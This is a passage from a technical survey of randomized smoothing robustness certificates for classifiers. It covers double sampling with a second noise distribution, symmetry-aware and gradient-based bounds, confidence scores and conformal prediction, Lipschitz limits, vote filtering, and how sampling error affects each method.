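We can estimate this chance because a random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. By Pythagoras, adding a noise vector ε to the perturbed input therefore gives a copy whose squared distance from x is about ‖ε‖² + r², where r is the length of the perturbation. The copy stays in the ball if ‖ε‖² is less than about σ²d − r². The squared length of generalized Gaussian noise has a long upper tail, so its median is below its mean. With a = 4, half of the noise vectors have a squared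 length below 0.918σ²d. At least half of the copies therefore stay in the ball if r² is below 0.082σ²d, or r is below 0.29σ√d.

On ImageNet this would be a radius of about 111σ, fourteen times what the theorem guarantees. The theorem's constant of 0.02 is smaller because it covers every a up to 15 and the proof uses rough inequalities. These inequalities also determine how large d must be. The proof works if d is at least 25,000 and the ball contains at least a fraction 20,000/d of the Gaussian noise, which is 13% for ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, too few for this proof, although the conclusion may still hold.

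The result requires the broad noise. If the prediction noise is ordinary Gaussian and the classifier is correct only inside the ball, no certificate can reach a fixed multiple of √d in every dimension, because the smoothed classifier's prediction changes at a smaller radius. The noisy copies of the input lie in a thin shell near the ball's edge, so a modest perturbation pushes most of them out. In our ball-shaped example with p = 0.8, going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies √d by 7 but raises the true radius only from 8.2σ to 21.5σ.

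### How strong is the assumption?

With σ = 0.5, the ball in the second theorem has a radius of about 194 on ImageNet, which is the distance an image moves when every pixel value changes by half its range. The theorem assumes that the base classifier is correct almost everywhere in this ball. The classifier may be wrong at isolated points, but a neural network's scores vary continuously, so a clearly misclassified point usually has a small region of misclassified points around it. A single ordinary adversarial example in the ball would then break the assumption.

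Even very rare errors can greatly reduce the certified radius. For ImageNet noise with a = 4 and an input with p = 0.8, errors on one in 10,000 of the noisy copies in the ball reduce the radius from about 111σ to less than 3.7σ. The worst-case classifier can put all these errors at the points whose directions from x are closest to the direction of δ. If δ has length 3.7σ, it moves at least half of the copies in the ball to these points. Fewer than half of all copies then keep the predicted class, so the certificate fails.

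The evidence for the assumption comes from 100 random ImageNet test images and a network that Salman and colleagues had trained to resist attacks under smoothing. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* plots the network's accuracy against the length of the noise. For many images, the network is almost always correct up to lengths near σ√d, and its accuracy then drops sharply.

This supports the idea of a reliable central ball, but the theorem requires more than "almost always", and no finite sample could prove that its requirement holds. The paper has no proof for classifiers that make some errors in the ball. In its simulations with relaxed versions of the assumption, the second measurement still gives larger radii than p alone, but they grow more slowly than √d.

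Shu and colleagues found further signs that trained networks do not satisfy the assumption. They varied the power η in the exponential factor of the generalized Gaussian density, which is 2 in the original method. In theory, if the classifier is correct throughout the ball, lowering η spreads the lengths more widely and usually increases the constant in front of σ√d. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, however, η = 8 gave better certificates than η = 2, which they attribute to errors inside the ball. The advantage of two measurements over one shrank as η grew, and they expect ordinary Gaussian noise to remain the limit that these certificates approach.

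On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the central ball is less reliable, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* tests the classifier under generalized Gaussian noise with four fifths of the original σ, instead of noise restricted to a ball. This noise is also concentrated closer to x, but it has no sharp cutoff and does not require the classifier to be perfect up to some distance.

### Many measurements on a grid

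Ettedgui and colleagues allow any finite number of measurement noises and call the resulting bounds noise-based certificates. They compare each bound with the perfect certificate, which is the actual classifier's lowest class probability over all allowed perturbed inputs. With enough noises, the bound gets as close to the perfect certificate as we like.

The proof uses prediction noise that is uniform over a large cube centred on the input. We cover the region this cube can reach under an allowed perturbation with a grid of small cubes, and measure the probability of the predicted class under uniform noise on each small cube. If that probability is 1, the base classifier returns the predicted class everywhere in the small cube except on a set of zero volume. We give each of these cubes the multiplier v/V, where v is the volume of a small cube and V is the volume of the large one, and give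 every other small cube zero.

The density of the perturbed prediction noise is 1/V wherever it is positive. On a small cube with multiplier v/V, the weighted density of the measurement noise is (v/V) × (1/v), which is also 1/V. The two sides of the rule are equal, so we may set ψ = 1 there. On the other small cubes inside the perturbed large cube, the weighted density is zero, so ψ = 0 by the rule.

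The resulting ψ assigns the predicted class only to small cubes that lie entirely in that class's decision region. It therefore never overestimates the true class probability, and it leaves out only the cubes that the decision boundary crosses. These cubes take up less and less volume as the grid becomes finer, provided that the boundary itself has zero volume. The same set of measurements works for every perturbation direction.

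Unlike the derivatives at x, the grid recovers the base classifier itself, so the same measurements would also work for other kinds of prediction noise in the region they cover. But the method needs too many cubes to be usable for images. Suppose the boundary is flat and parallel to a face of the large cube. To lose at most 0.01 of the probability, we need 100 small cubes along each side, which means 10,000 measurements in two dimensions and 100³⁰⁷², or 10⁶¹⁴⁴, for a CIFAR-10 image. Even dividing each side in two would produce about 10⁹²⁵ cubes.

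The theorem gets around the impossibility results in principle, but it gives no reason to expect that testing a few more kinds of noise will provide enough information.

### When we know the shape of the boundary

We need far fewer measurements if we know what kind of boundary to expect. Ettedgui and colleagues consider a classifier that assigns the other class to a cone of unknown angle. They prove that testing it under uniform noise on two balls of different sizes around x determines the angle, so we can compute the perfect certificate. The same holds when two flat boundaries enclose a wedge.

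If only the cone's angle is unknown, one ball that reaches into the cone is enough to find it, because a wider cone always takes up more of the ball. Balls of different sizes help when the distance to the cone's tip is also unknown. We can enlarge the ball until the class probability first drops below 1, which gives the distance, and then use larger balls to find the angle.

These results don't come from the generalized lemma, which searches over every function with values between 0 and 1, including functions that aren't cones, such as the average of two different cones. Here, prior knowledge excludes almost all of these functions, leaving a family of cones with one or two parameters, and the measurements select one cone from that family. If the boundary isn't a cone, the certificate may be wrong. Noise-based certificates that don't use such prior knowledge are valid for any base classifier.

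Many neural networks have boundaries made of flat pieces. Ettedgui and colleagues suggest, as a direction for research and without a proof, that a limited number of concentric noises might map the edges between these pieces. But an image classifier can have a very large number of pieces, and testing with noise that is the same in all directions measures how much of the other class lies at each distance, not in which direction it lies.

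Ettedgui and colleagues did not implement any certificate with several noises, and they say the main obstacle is fitting the multipliers. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a working version with more than two noises. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* and the follow-up by Shu and colleagues both use one noise for prediction and one for measurement. Recent work often omits the second measurement, and the certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues from November 2026 still depend on the classifier only through p.

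## Which other facts about a classifier can serve as constraints?

The generalized lemma can use any fact about the classifier that has the form ∫ψ(z)h(z)dz = c, where h is a known function. The integral is linear in ψ, so if a fair coin toss at every query decides which of two classifiers answers, the integral for this mixture is the average of its values for the two classifiers. Class probabilities under any noise distribution have this property, and so do the components of the gradient. The product of the answers at two points u and v does not. If one classifier returns the predicted class only at u and the other only at v, then ψ(u)ψ(v) is 0 for each of them but 1/4 for the mixture.

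The lemma requires the constraints to be finite in number as well as linear. If rotating an input never changes the classifier's prediction, for example, we get infinitely many linear equations, one for each pair of inputs related by a rotation. We can often rewrite such a problem so that the lemma applies, but some facts need a different kind of optimisation. The table sorts the main cases for Gaussian noise.

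| Known fact | Does it fit the lemma? | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| class probability | yes | half-space |
| class probability and gradient | yes | slab, for Euclidean perturbations |
| class probability under a second noise | yes | depends on the second noise |
| answers unchanged by rotation | after grouping the inputs that rotations connect | symmetric region |
| answers on mirrored pairs of noisy copies | after splitting ψ into two functions | slab and a separate half-space |
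| how often a score exceeds several thresholds | after splitting the score at the thresholds | staircase |
| limit on how fast a score changes | no | ramp |
| class probability among the copies that a filter keeps | only if we know the filter | the part of a half-space that the filter keeps |

### Symmetry

Some models are designed to give the same output when their input changes in certain ways. For example, a model that classifies point clouds, which are lists of points such as those from a laser scan, may give the same answer when we shift, rotate or reorder the points. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) was the first paper to use such knowledge to strengthen certificates.

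Schuchardt and Günnemann add independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of every point in a cloud. The noise has the same distribution in all directions, so the smoothed classifier inherits the symmetry of the base classifier. This symmetry alone enlarges the certified region. For a model that ignores rotations, if we can rotate a perturbed cloud into the certified ball around the clean one, the smoothed classifier must classify both clouds the same way. For a model that ignores shifts, we can subtract the average displacement of the points from the perturbation, and only the remainder has to be shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). Schuchardt and Günnemann call this an orbit-based certificate, because the orbit of an input is the set of all its transformed versions.

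The orbit-based certificate uses the symmetry only after the search for a worst case. The search still allows half-spaces, which a rotation-invariant classifier cannot have as decision regions. We can exclude them because a symmetric ψ has the same value throughout each orbit, which lets us choose one representative input per orbit and treat ψ as a function of the representatives. Once we know how often each noise distribution produces inputs in each orbit, the classical lemma solves the resulting problem, which has one constraint.

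The simplest example is a classifier of single points in the plane whose output doesn't change when the point is rotated about the origin, so it can depend only on the point's distance from the origin. If the clean point is at the origin, with p = 0.8 and σ = 1, the worst-case classifier assigns the predicted class to a disc of radius 1.79, and the certified radius is 1.46, compared with 0.84 without the rotation constraint. If the clean point is 10 units from the origin, the worst case for a move directly outwards is again a disc, but its edge is almost flat on the scale of the noise. The certified distance in that direction is therefore only about 0.84, although rotating the point still has no effect.

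For a general cloud X and a perturbed cloud X′, the worst-case classifier assigns the predicted class to a noisy cloud Z where

β(Z, X′)/β(Z, X) ≤ κ.

Here β(Z, X) is the integral of exp(⟨tZ, X⟩/σ²) over all transformations t, where ⟨tZ, X⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The threshold κ makes the class probability at X equal to p. The rule resembles the classical likelihood ratio, but it compares integrals over whole orbits.

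Restricting the search in this way does not improve the orbit-based certificate for shifts, because that certificate is already tight. For rotations in two or three dimensions, Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that the tight bound is strictly higher than the orbit-based one for every perturbation that is not a rotation. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, they can certify a rescaling of length 0.73 instead of about 0.4 if the cloud's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, is 0.01. The advantage shrinks as the norm grows relative to the noise, as it did for the single point.

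Real point clouds have large norms compared with the noise. The average norm was 10.67 for handwritten digits and 19.17 for three-dimensional object models, and classifiers stayed above 50% accuracy only when σ was much smaller than that. Schuchardt and Günnemann tested perturbations of length 0.1, with σ = 0.1, followed by rotations of up to 10 degrees. The ordinary certificate covered almost none of the inputs once the rotation reached 2 degrees, while rotation barely affected the two certificates that use symmetry, the tight one and the orbit-based one. But the tight certificate covered no input that the orbit-based one missed. For reordering and reflection, only the orbit-based certificate is available, since Schuchardt and Günnemann did not derive tight versions.

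### Mirrored pairs of noisy copies

The gradient helps because it shows whether the other classes lie mostly on one side of x. Levine and colleagues get similar information with a method that takes less computation, called Gaussian dipole smoothing. For every noisy copy x + ε, they also query the base classifier at the mirror image x − ε. If both copies get some other class, no perturbation can move x towards both, because they lie on opposite sides of it.

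Let p_both be the probability that both copies get the predicted class, which is the average of ψ(x + ε)ψ(x − ε). This average is quadratic in ψ. Levine and colleagues make the problem linear by using two unknown functions. The first, ψ_S, is the product, and it has the same value at x + ε and x − ε. The second is the remainder, ψ_N = ψ − ψ_S. Their integrals under the noise are p_both and p_one = p − p_both, and the class probability after the perturbation is the sum of one integral for each function. If we ignore every other connection between ψ_S and ψ_N, we can minimise the two integrals separately. The bound remains valid because ignoring these connections can only add candidates.

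The classical lemma makes ψ_N a half-space with probability p_one. For ψ_S we group each point with its mirror image, as we grouped rotated inputs above, and the lemma gives a slab centred on x. The lower bound after a perturbation of length r is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_one) − r/σ) + Φ(w − r/σ) − Φ(−w − r/σ), with w = Φ⁻¹((1 + p_both)/2).

The half-space lies on the far side of the slab from the perturbed input and does not overlap the slab. Their union is therefore the decision region of a real classifier with exactly the measured values of p_both and p_one. So the bound is tight, even though we ignored some constraints to derive it.

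The table shows the certified radius for p = 0.8 and σ = 1.

| Pairs in which neither copy gets the predicted class | p_both | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 4% | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.27 |

If no such pairs exist, the slab and the half-space join to form the half-space of the classical lemma. If the answers on the two copies were independent, such pairs would be expected to make up 4% of the total. If they make up 20%, the other classes are arranged symmetrically around x, and the radius is the same as for a gradient of zero. The dipole certificate therefore has the same upper limit as the gradient certificate for Euclidean perturbations. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it gave modest gains, mostly for images whose certified radius was already small.

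### Confidence scores

Most classifiers compute a confidence score F(z) between 0 and 1 for each class and return the class with the highest score. Smoothing by majority vote discards the scores, so a noisy copy of the input classified with 51% confidence counts as much as one classified with 99%. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) averages the scores instead and certifies that the average stays above a chosen level. When the scores of all classes add up to one, a class with an average above one half is guaranteed to have the highest average.

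A score between 0 and 1 is a probability function, so the classical bound holds with the average score in place of p. The worst case is a model that scores 1 in a half-space and 0 elsewhere, which poorly describes a model that scores 0.55 at every input. The constant model's average score never changes, yet with σ = 1 the classical bound certifies a radius of only 0.13.

To rule out such worst cases, Kumar and colleagues measure how often the score reaches each of several thresholds s₁ < s₂ < … < s_n. The condition that the score is at least s_j is nonlinear in F, but we can make it linear by introducing a function ψ_j for each threshold, equal to 1 where F(z) ≥ s_j and 0 elsewhere. The constraint is then linear in ψ_j, whose integral under the noise around x must equal p_j, the probability that the score reaches s_j.

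Kumar and colleagues apply the classical lemma to one threshold at a time. In general, solving such problems separately could give worst cases that no single model produces. Here, though, every worst case is a half-space perpendicular to the same perturbation, and a higher threshold has a smaller half-space inside the larger ones. A score that falls in steps along the perturbation, like a staircase, attains all the worst cases at once. The separate solutions therefore also solve the joint problem, and the resulting bound on the average score is tight:

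s₁Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ) + Σ (s_j − s_{j−1}) Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_j) − r/σ), with the sum from j = 2 to n.

Suppose σ = 1 and the score is 0.9 on 80% of the noisy copies and 0.4 on the rest. The average score is 0.8, so we can certify a radius of 0.84. If we also know the two values and their frequencies, the lower bound on the average at distance r is 0.4 + 0.5Φ(0.84 − r). This stays above one half up to a radius of 1.68, twice the radius we get from the average alone.

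Splitting the score at thresholds can also help with facts that are quadratic in F. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) bounds the score's average squared distance from a fixed value. It uses estimated threshold probabilities and assumes that every score between two neighbouring thresholds lies at whichever of the two is farther from that value.

### Prediction sets that survive a perturbation

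Bounds on scores are also useful in conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single one. The user chooses how often the set should contain the true label, for example 90% of the time. The method scores the true label of each labelled calibration example and finds a threshold that about 90% of these scores reach. For a new input, it returns every label whose score reaches this threshold. The chosen rate is guaranteed only if the new input is drawn in the same way as the calibration examples, so an attacker who perturbs the input can break the guarantee.

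One remedy is to compute an upper bound on each label's score before the attack and keep the label if the bound reaches the threshold. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) defines the search set for this bound as the smallest set certain to include the clean input. If the attacker can move the input by at most r in Euclidean length, this is the ball of radius r around the received input. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to calibrate the threshold on lower bounds for the scores of the clean calibration examples. The true label's score on a perturbed test input is at least as high as the lower bound for the clean test input, so the prediction set contains the true label at least as often as guaranteed.

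The first method to use smoothing for this purpose, by Gendler and colleagues, relies only on the average score. As *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains, they apply Φ⁻¹ to the average. The result changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so they loosen the threshold by r/σ. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) adds a bound that uses the distribution of scores over several thresholds, as Kumar and colleagues do.

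The extra information can tighten the bound and so keep more wrong labels out of the set. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the attacker can move the input by σ/2, and a wrong label has an average score of 0.35. If we know only the average, the label's score at the clean input could be as high as 0.55, so we must include it. If we also know that the score is 0.3 on 90% of the noisy copies and 0.8 on the other 10%, the upper bound drops to 0.41 and we can leave the label out.

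### Limits on how fast the score changes

The worst cases so far all contain jumps, but a neural network's score varies continuously. If the score has Lipschitz constant L, its values at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. This gives a separate inequality for every pair of inputs, and we can't replace these inequalities with a finite number of integrals. Grouping inputs doesn't help either, because the Lipschitz bound allows nearby inputs to have different scores.

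Delattre and colleagues, in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, therefore use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem about the best way to steer a system whose controls have limits. Here the quantity to steer is the score along one direction, and the control is its slope, which must stay between −L and L. They fix the average score at p and look for the model whose smoothed score changes fastest. The solution is a ramp, with a score of 0 up to some point, then a rise at the maximum slope L, and a score of 1 from there on. With σ = 1, the steepest possible slope of the smoothed score is

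L(Φ(s₀ + 1/L) − Φ(s₀)),

where s₀ is the start of the ramp and depends on p. As L grows, the ramp becomes a step and we recover the classical half-space.

The gain depends on the ramp's width, 1/L, relative to the noise. Delattre and colleagues illustrate their radius with L = 4 and σ = 0.12, values based on a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. With an average score of 0.8, the worst-case ramp gives a radius of 0.119, compared with 0.101 for the half-space. With L = 25, the increase is about half a per cent.

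A valid certificate needs a proved upper limit on L, which is hard to get for ordinary networks. Multiplying the limits for the individual layers is valid but can be extremely loose. For a standard 110-layer network trained with noise of σ = 0.25, this product is about 3 × 10¹², while a search for the steepest change near the inputs found only 25. For the specially designed network, the product is 9 and the search found 7.9. Because such a search may miss steeper changes, Delattre and colleagues present the radii they derive from it as approximations, not guarantees. Their results suggest that smoothness explains part of the gap between certified and observed robustness, but they don't yet certify the difference.

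We may also know the classifier's model type. Lee and colleagues consider decision trees that use each yes-or-no feature at most once. A mixture of two such trees is generally not another such tree, so the candidates do not form a convex set and the lemma does not apply. But changes in one branch do not affect the other, so a computer can work upwards from the leaves to find the most damaging way to divide a given number of changes between the branches. On a dataset of molecules with 1,024 features, the exact worst-case probability differed from the lemma's bound by 0.36 on average for one changed feature and by 0.40 for two. Knowing the model type can therefore tighten the bound far more than another measurement would, if we can solve the restricted problem.

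### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Some systems filter the noisy copies before counting votes, for example by dropping those on which the model has low confidence. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies how this filtering affects the certificate. Filtering restricts which noisy copies vote, whereas symmetry and smoothness restrict ψ itself.

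Let κ(z) be 1 if the filter keeps the copy z and 0 if it discards it. The predicted class's share of the remaining votes is

∫κψq₀ / ∫κq₀.

If we know κ, we can compute the denominator, so the share is linear in ψ. The classical lemma then applies to the two noise distributions restricted to the copies that the filter keeps. But if the filter depends on a neural network's confidence, κ is as unknown as ψ. We can then treat the product κψ as the unknown function. Its integral against q₀ is the probability that a noisy copy both passes the filter and gets the predicted class, and this probability is linear in κψ.

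These two probabilities can be very different. If a filter discards nine out of ten copies and the classifier assigns the predicted class to 90% of the rest, that class has a share of 0.9 but a joint probability of 0.09. Using the joint probabilities in the usual formula with a runner-up always gives a valid certificate.

Using the shares in that formula can certify too large a radius. Suppose that σ = 1 and that a filter on the number line keeps only copies below −3, which the classifier assigns to class A, and copies above 3, which it assigns to class B. At x = −0.21, class A gets 80% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.84. But the votes are tied at 0, so the prediction changes just beyond a distance of 0.21, which is the radius that the joint probabilities give. If we move the cutoffs farther out, class A's share reaches 80% even closer to 0. The shares alone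 therefore guarantee no positive radius when any filter is allowed, as Khilji and colleagues prove. If the filter keeps a convex set of inputs, however, the usual formula remains valid for the shares.

They also tested a published CIFAR-10 model that keeps only noisy copies with confidence above 0.9. When they applied the usual formula to the shares, 60% of the test images counted as correctly classified and robust at radius 0.5. The valid certificate, computed from joint probabilities, covered 32%, fewer than the 39% for the same model without the filter. In a separate search over 128 images, they confirmed 12 class flips at distances smaller than the radius computed from the shares.

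## How much of the improvement survives when probabilities must be estimated?

Sampling error removes part of every gain from extra constraints, and the size of the loss depends on what we measure. A good estimator of the gradient keeps most of the gain in Euclidean radius, though that gain is modest even without sampling error. Measuring the class probability inside a ball around x loses far more, because its largest gains require a probability of exactly 1, which we can't prove from a finite sample. In experiments, using a second noise distribution raised certified accuracy by a few percentage points, but not above the best results of ordinary Gaussian smoothing.

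### From exact values to intervals

To estimate a class probability, we run the base classifier on N noisy copies of the input and count how many get the predicted class. The usual lower estimate is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the class probability at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a small chance α. Researchers usually set α = 0.001, so for any given input, the chance that the estimate exceeds the true probability is at most 1 in 1,000.

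If all N copies get the predicted class, the lower estimate is α^(1/N). For N = 100,000 this is 0.99993, which gives a certified radius of 3.81σ. This is the largest radius any input can get from a sample of that size, however robust the classifier is. Using ten times as many copies raises the maximum only to 4.35σ.

With several measurements, the certificate is valid only if every interval contains its true value. The chance that at least one interval misses is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so each of two measurements is usually allowed a failure probability of α/2. The measurements may also have to share the available model runs. Both changes lower the estimate of p, and the certificate shrinks unless the second measurement is informative enough to make up for this.

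The table shows the loss for an input on which every copy gets the predicted class. Each method has 100,000 model runs and a total failure probability of 0.001.

| Measurements | Proved by the sample | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| class probability only | p ≥ 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| class probability and a gradient estimate too loose to help | p ≥ 0.99992 | 3.79σ |
| mirrored pairs of copies | p_both ≥ 0.99985 | 3.79σ |
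| class probability and an uninformative second noise | p ≥ 0.99985 | 3.61σ |

The gradient estimate can reuse the noisy copies that measure p, so only the failure probability has to be split between the two estimates. A second noise distribution needs its own copies, which leaves 50,000 for p. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* therefore skips the second distribution on ImageNet when the first half of the sample contains no errors, and uses the other half to estimate p as well.

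Splitting reduces the radius much less on inputs where the classifier is less certain. If 80% of the copies get the predicted class, halving the sample and the failure probability lowers the radius only from 0.83σ to 0.82σ. An extra constraint can also help most on these inputs.

### Choosing the safe end of each interval

Once we have intervals, the certificate must hold for every combination of values inside them. As before, the lower end of an interval is safe to use if its multiplier is positive, and the upper end if it is negative. For Euclidean perturbations, the gradient certificate always uses a lower estimate of p and an upper estimate of the gradient's length, because a longer gradient gives a smaller radius. Levine and colleagues mistakenly write at one point that a lower bound on the length is enough, but the error formula they then prove gives an upper bound.

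With two noises, the end of the interval for p that gives a safe bound can change from one input to the next. In the four-cell example, suppose the sample puts p between 0.79 and 0.81 and p₂, the probability under the second noise, between 0.91 and 0.93. Using both lower ends gives a bound of 0.76. But the multiplier of p is negative here, and a classifier with p = 0.81 and p₂ = 0.91 has a class probability of only 0.74 after the perturbation, so a certificate of 0.76 would be wrong for it.

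*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* therefore finds the lowest bound over the whole rectangle of possible values. Let B(p, p₂) be the exact bound for a given pair. Two properties make the search fast:

- B is convex. Averaging the worst-case classifiers for two pairs gives a candidate for the average pair, so B there cannot exceed the average of its two values.
- If we fix p and let p₂ vary freely, the second constraint disappears, and the lowest value of B is the classical bound, which never falls as p rises. The value of p₂ at which B is lowest never falls either. The same is true with p and p₂ exchanged.

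The algorithm first sets p to the lower end of its interval and computes the p₂ that the classical worst-case classifier would have. If this value is above the lower end of p₂'s interval, the bound is lowest when p₂ equals this value, or the upper end of the interval if the value lies beyond it. Otherwise, the algorithm sets p₂ to the lower end of its interval, computes the p that the worst-case classifier for p₂ alone would have, and sets p to the nearest value in its interval.

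In the example, the classical worst case for p = 0.79 has p₂ = 0.445, far below its interval, so p₂ is set to 0.91. The classical worst case for p₂ = 0.91 alone has p = 0.82, and the nearest allowed value of p is 0.81. Each step uses only the classical lemma.

For any number of constraints, we replace each cᵢ in the dual formula D(k) by the lower end of its interval if kᵢ is positive and by the upper end if kᵢ is negative, then maximise over k. Every choice of k gives a bound valid for all values in the intervals. In our example, k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 5 give −0.81 + 5 × 0.91 − 3 = 0.74, so no lower value is possible within the rectangle.

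### Estimating the length of the gradient

The gradient is 1/σ² times the average of the noise vectors, where a vector counts as zero if its noisy copy gets another class. When the gradient's length is estimated from a sample, each of the d coordinates has its own random error, and the squares of these errors add to the squared length. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.8, σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, the sample average would have a length of about 0.16 even if the true gradient were zero, while the largest possible gradient length for this p is 0.28. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that measuring the full gradient accurately enough would take 10 billion samples on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet.

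The certificate depends only on the gradient's length, so we can avoid most of this penalty by estimating the gradient separately from two independent samples and taking the dot product of the two estimates. Because the samples are independent, the errors cancel on average, leaving the squared length.

Levine and colleagues apply this idea to single copies. They divide the sample into n = N/2 pairs, take the dot product of the two noise vectors in each pair if both copies get the predicted class, and average the results. With failure probability η, the true value of (σ‖gradient‖)² exceeds the estimate by at most

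4√(d ln(1/η)/n).

To keep this error fixed, the number of samples must grow in proportion to d. Mohapatra and colleagues first average the vectors within each half of the sample and then take a single dot product. This is equivalent to averaging the dot products of all N²/4 pairs with one copy from each half, instead of only N/2 pairs. The error due to dimension is then proportional to √d/N, so the number of samples only has to grow in proportion to √d. They also subtract one half from each answer before multiplying by the noise vector. This leaves the average unchanged, because the noise has mean zero, but reduces the variation.

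The table compares the two methods for σ = 1 and a failure probability of 0.0005. It shows the upper limit on the gradient's length when the estimated dot product is zero. For p = 0.8, a limit above 0.28 provides no information.

| Input | Model runs | Limit by Levine and colleagues | Limit by Mohapatra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| digit of 7 × 7 pixels | 1 million | 0.33 | not applicable |
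| digit of 7 × 7 pixels | 10 million | 0.19 | not applicable |
| CIFAR-10 image | 200,000 | 1.39 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet photograph | 1.25 million | 2.33 | 0.04 |

The second method's proof requires at least 133 coordinates at this failure probability, so it does not cover the small digits. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, but about six times as many model runs are enough for the same accuracy.

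A limit of 0.04 preserves most of the possible gain. For an input with p = 0.8 and a gradient of zero, the exact certificate raises the radius from 0.84 to 1.27. With 200,000 model runs, the estimated certificate raises it from 0.83 to about 1.17.

Certificates for other perturbation norms depend on other facts about the gradient. The ℓ1 certificate also uses the largest gradient component, and the number of samples needed to estimate it grows only with the logarithm of d. For attacks that limit the largest change to any coordinate, the certificate uses the sum of the absolute components. The number of samples needed to estimate this sum again grows in proportion to d, which Mohapatra and colleagues call impractical. In general, they still obtain the radius for these attacks by dividing the Euclidean radius by √d.

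### Finding the multipliers

For the gradient certificate with Euclidean perturbations, we only need to find the two planes that bound the slab. With two noises, we must find the multipliers k₁ and k₂ for every radius we try. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* finds them with two binary searches when the second noise is the prediction noise restricted to a ball around x.

They work because the rule then has separate thresholds for the likelihood ratio inside and outside the ball. The procedure for a given radius is:

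1. Choose the least favourable p and p₂ within their intervals.
2. Adjust the inside threshold until the worst-case region has probability p₂ under the second noise.
3. Adjust the outside threshold until the part of the region outside the ball has probability p − νp₂ under the prediction noise, where ν is the share of that noise in the ball.
4. Compute the region's probability after the perturbation and compare it with one half.

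A third binary search, around these steps, finds the largest radius that passes.

The probabilities in steps 2 to 4 are integrals over thousands of coordinates, but symmetry reduces them to integrals over one variable, the length of the noise vector. Both noise distributions around x have the same density in all directions, so among noise vectors of a fixed length, the rule depends only on the angle between the vector and the perturbation. The points that satisfy it form a cap on a sphere, or the rest of the sphere, and the beta distribution gives the cap's share of the surface.

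Numerical errors could still make the result too high, so the procedure allows for an integration error of up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and takes the safe end of each final search interval. The calculation took about 3 seconds for an ImageNet photograph, while running the network on the noisy copies took around 200. If the second noise is a narrower version of the first, instead of a restricted one, the thresholds no longer separate, so the program must search for both multipliers together.

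The search is harder with more than two noises, and Ettedgui and colleagues found two ways to simplify it. The first applies when we measure the classifier under n uniform noises on balls with the same centre. The edges of the balls divide space into n shells, counting the innermost ball as a shell, and the weighted sum of the densities is constant within each shell. Apart from ties, the part of each shell inside the support of the perturbed noise is therefore either entirely in the worst-case region or entirely outside it. This leaves at most 2ⁿ candidate regions, so the exact values of the multipliers no longer matter.

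With uniform noise, the problem is instead that volumes in high dimensions can be too small or too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. Ettedgui and colleagues give the example of a ball with a volume of about e^(−1504) in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image.

The second simplification by Ettedgui and colleagues is for Gaussian noises with different standard deviations, and it avoids high-dimensional integrals. If the prediction noise is also the same in all directions, the rule depends only on the distance along the perturbation and the distance from the line through x in that direction. The first has a normal distribution and the second a chi distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom (the paper prints d − 2, but the space perpendicular to a line has d − 1 dimensions). We can therefore test a set of multipliers by sampling pairs of these distances, without running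 the classifier again. We must still search for the multipliers, which Ettedgui and colleagues consider difficult.

### Experiments with the gradient

Mohapatra and colleagues compared the ordinary certificate with the gradient certificate on the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained. For each certificate, they used 200,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet, with a failure probability of 0.001. At each radius, they reported the best result among four noise levels from 0.12 to 1. For Euclidean perturbations, the gradient certificate only marginally raised certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius.

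Estimation error is probably not the main reason, since the estimator could have preserved most of the gain at these sample sizes. Many images have class probabilities close to 1, where even an exact gradient adds little, and others may have gradients near the maximum. The larger gains for ℓ1 perturbations and for changes to the red channel remained when probabilities were estimated. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with 4 million samples per image, certified accuracy also rose slightly for attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value.

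Levine and colleagues had to use much smaller inputs because their estimator requires more samples. They shrank MNIST digits to 7 × 7 pixels and tried between 100,000 and 100 million samples per image with σ = 0.25. The radii did not increase significantly until they used 10 million samples, which is also when their limit on the gradient's length first drops below 0.28. When they reduced the digits further, to ten numbers each, using the gradient helped slightly with 1 million samples.

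Their method with mirrored pairs does not depend on the dimension in this way, so they could test it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It improved many radii with 100,000 model runs and more of them with 1 million. Where it reduced a radius, the loss was typically below 1%. In one ImageNet test, rounding made the losses look larger for many images. The program recorded radii to three significant figures, which turned a loss of about 0.6% into one of just over 1%.

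### Experiments with a second noise

Even a perfect sample from the second noise distribution cannot prove that p₂ is 1. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* uses 50,000 noisy copies of the input for each noise distribution, with a failure probability of 0.0005. If all 50,000 copies inside the ball get the predicted class, we know only that p₂ is at least 0.99985, so the classifier may still assign another class to up to 1.5 in every 10,000 copies there.

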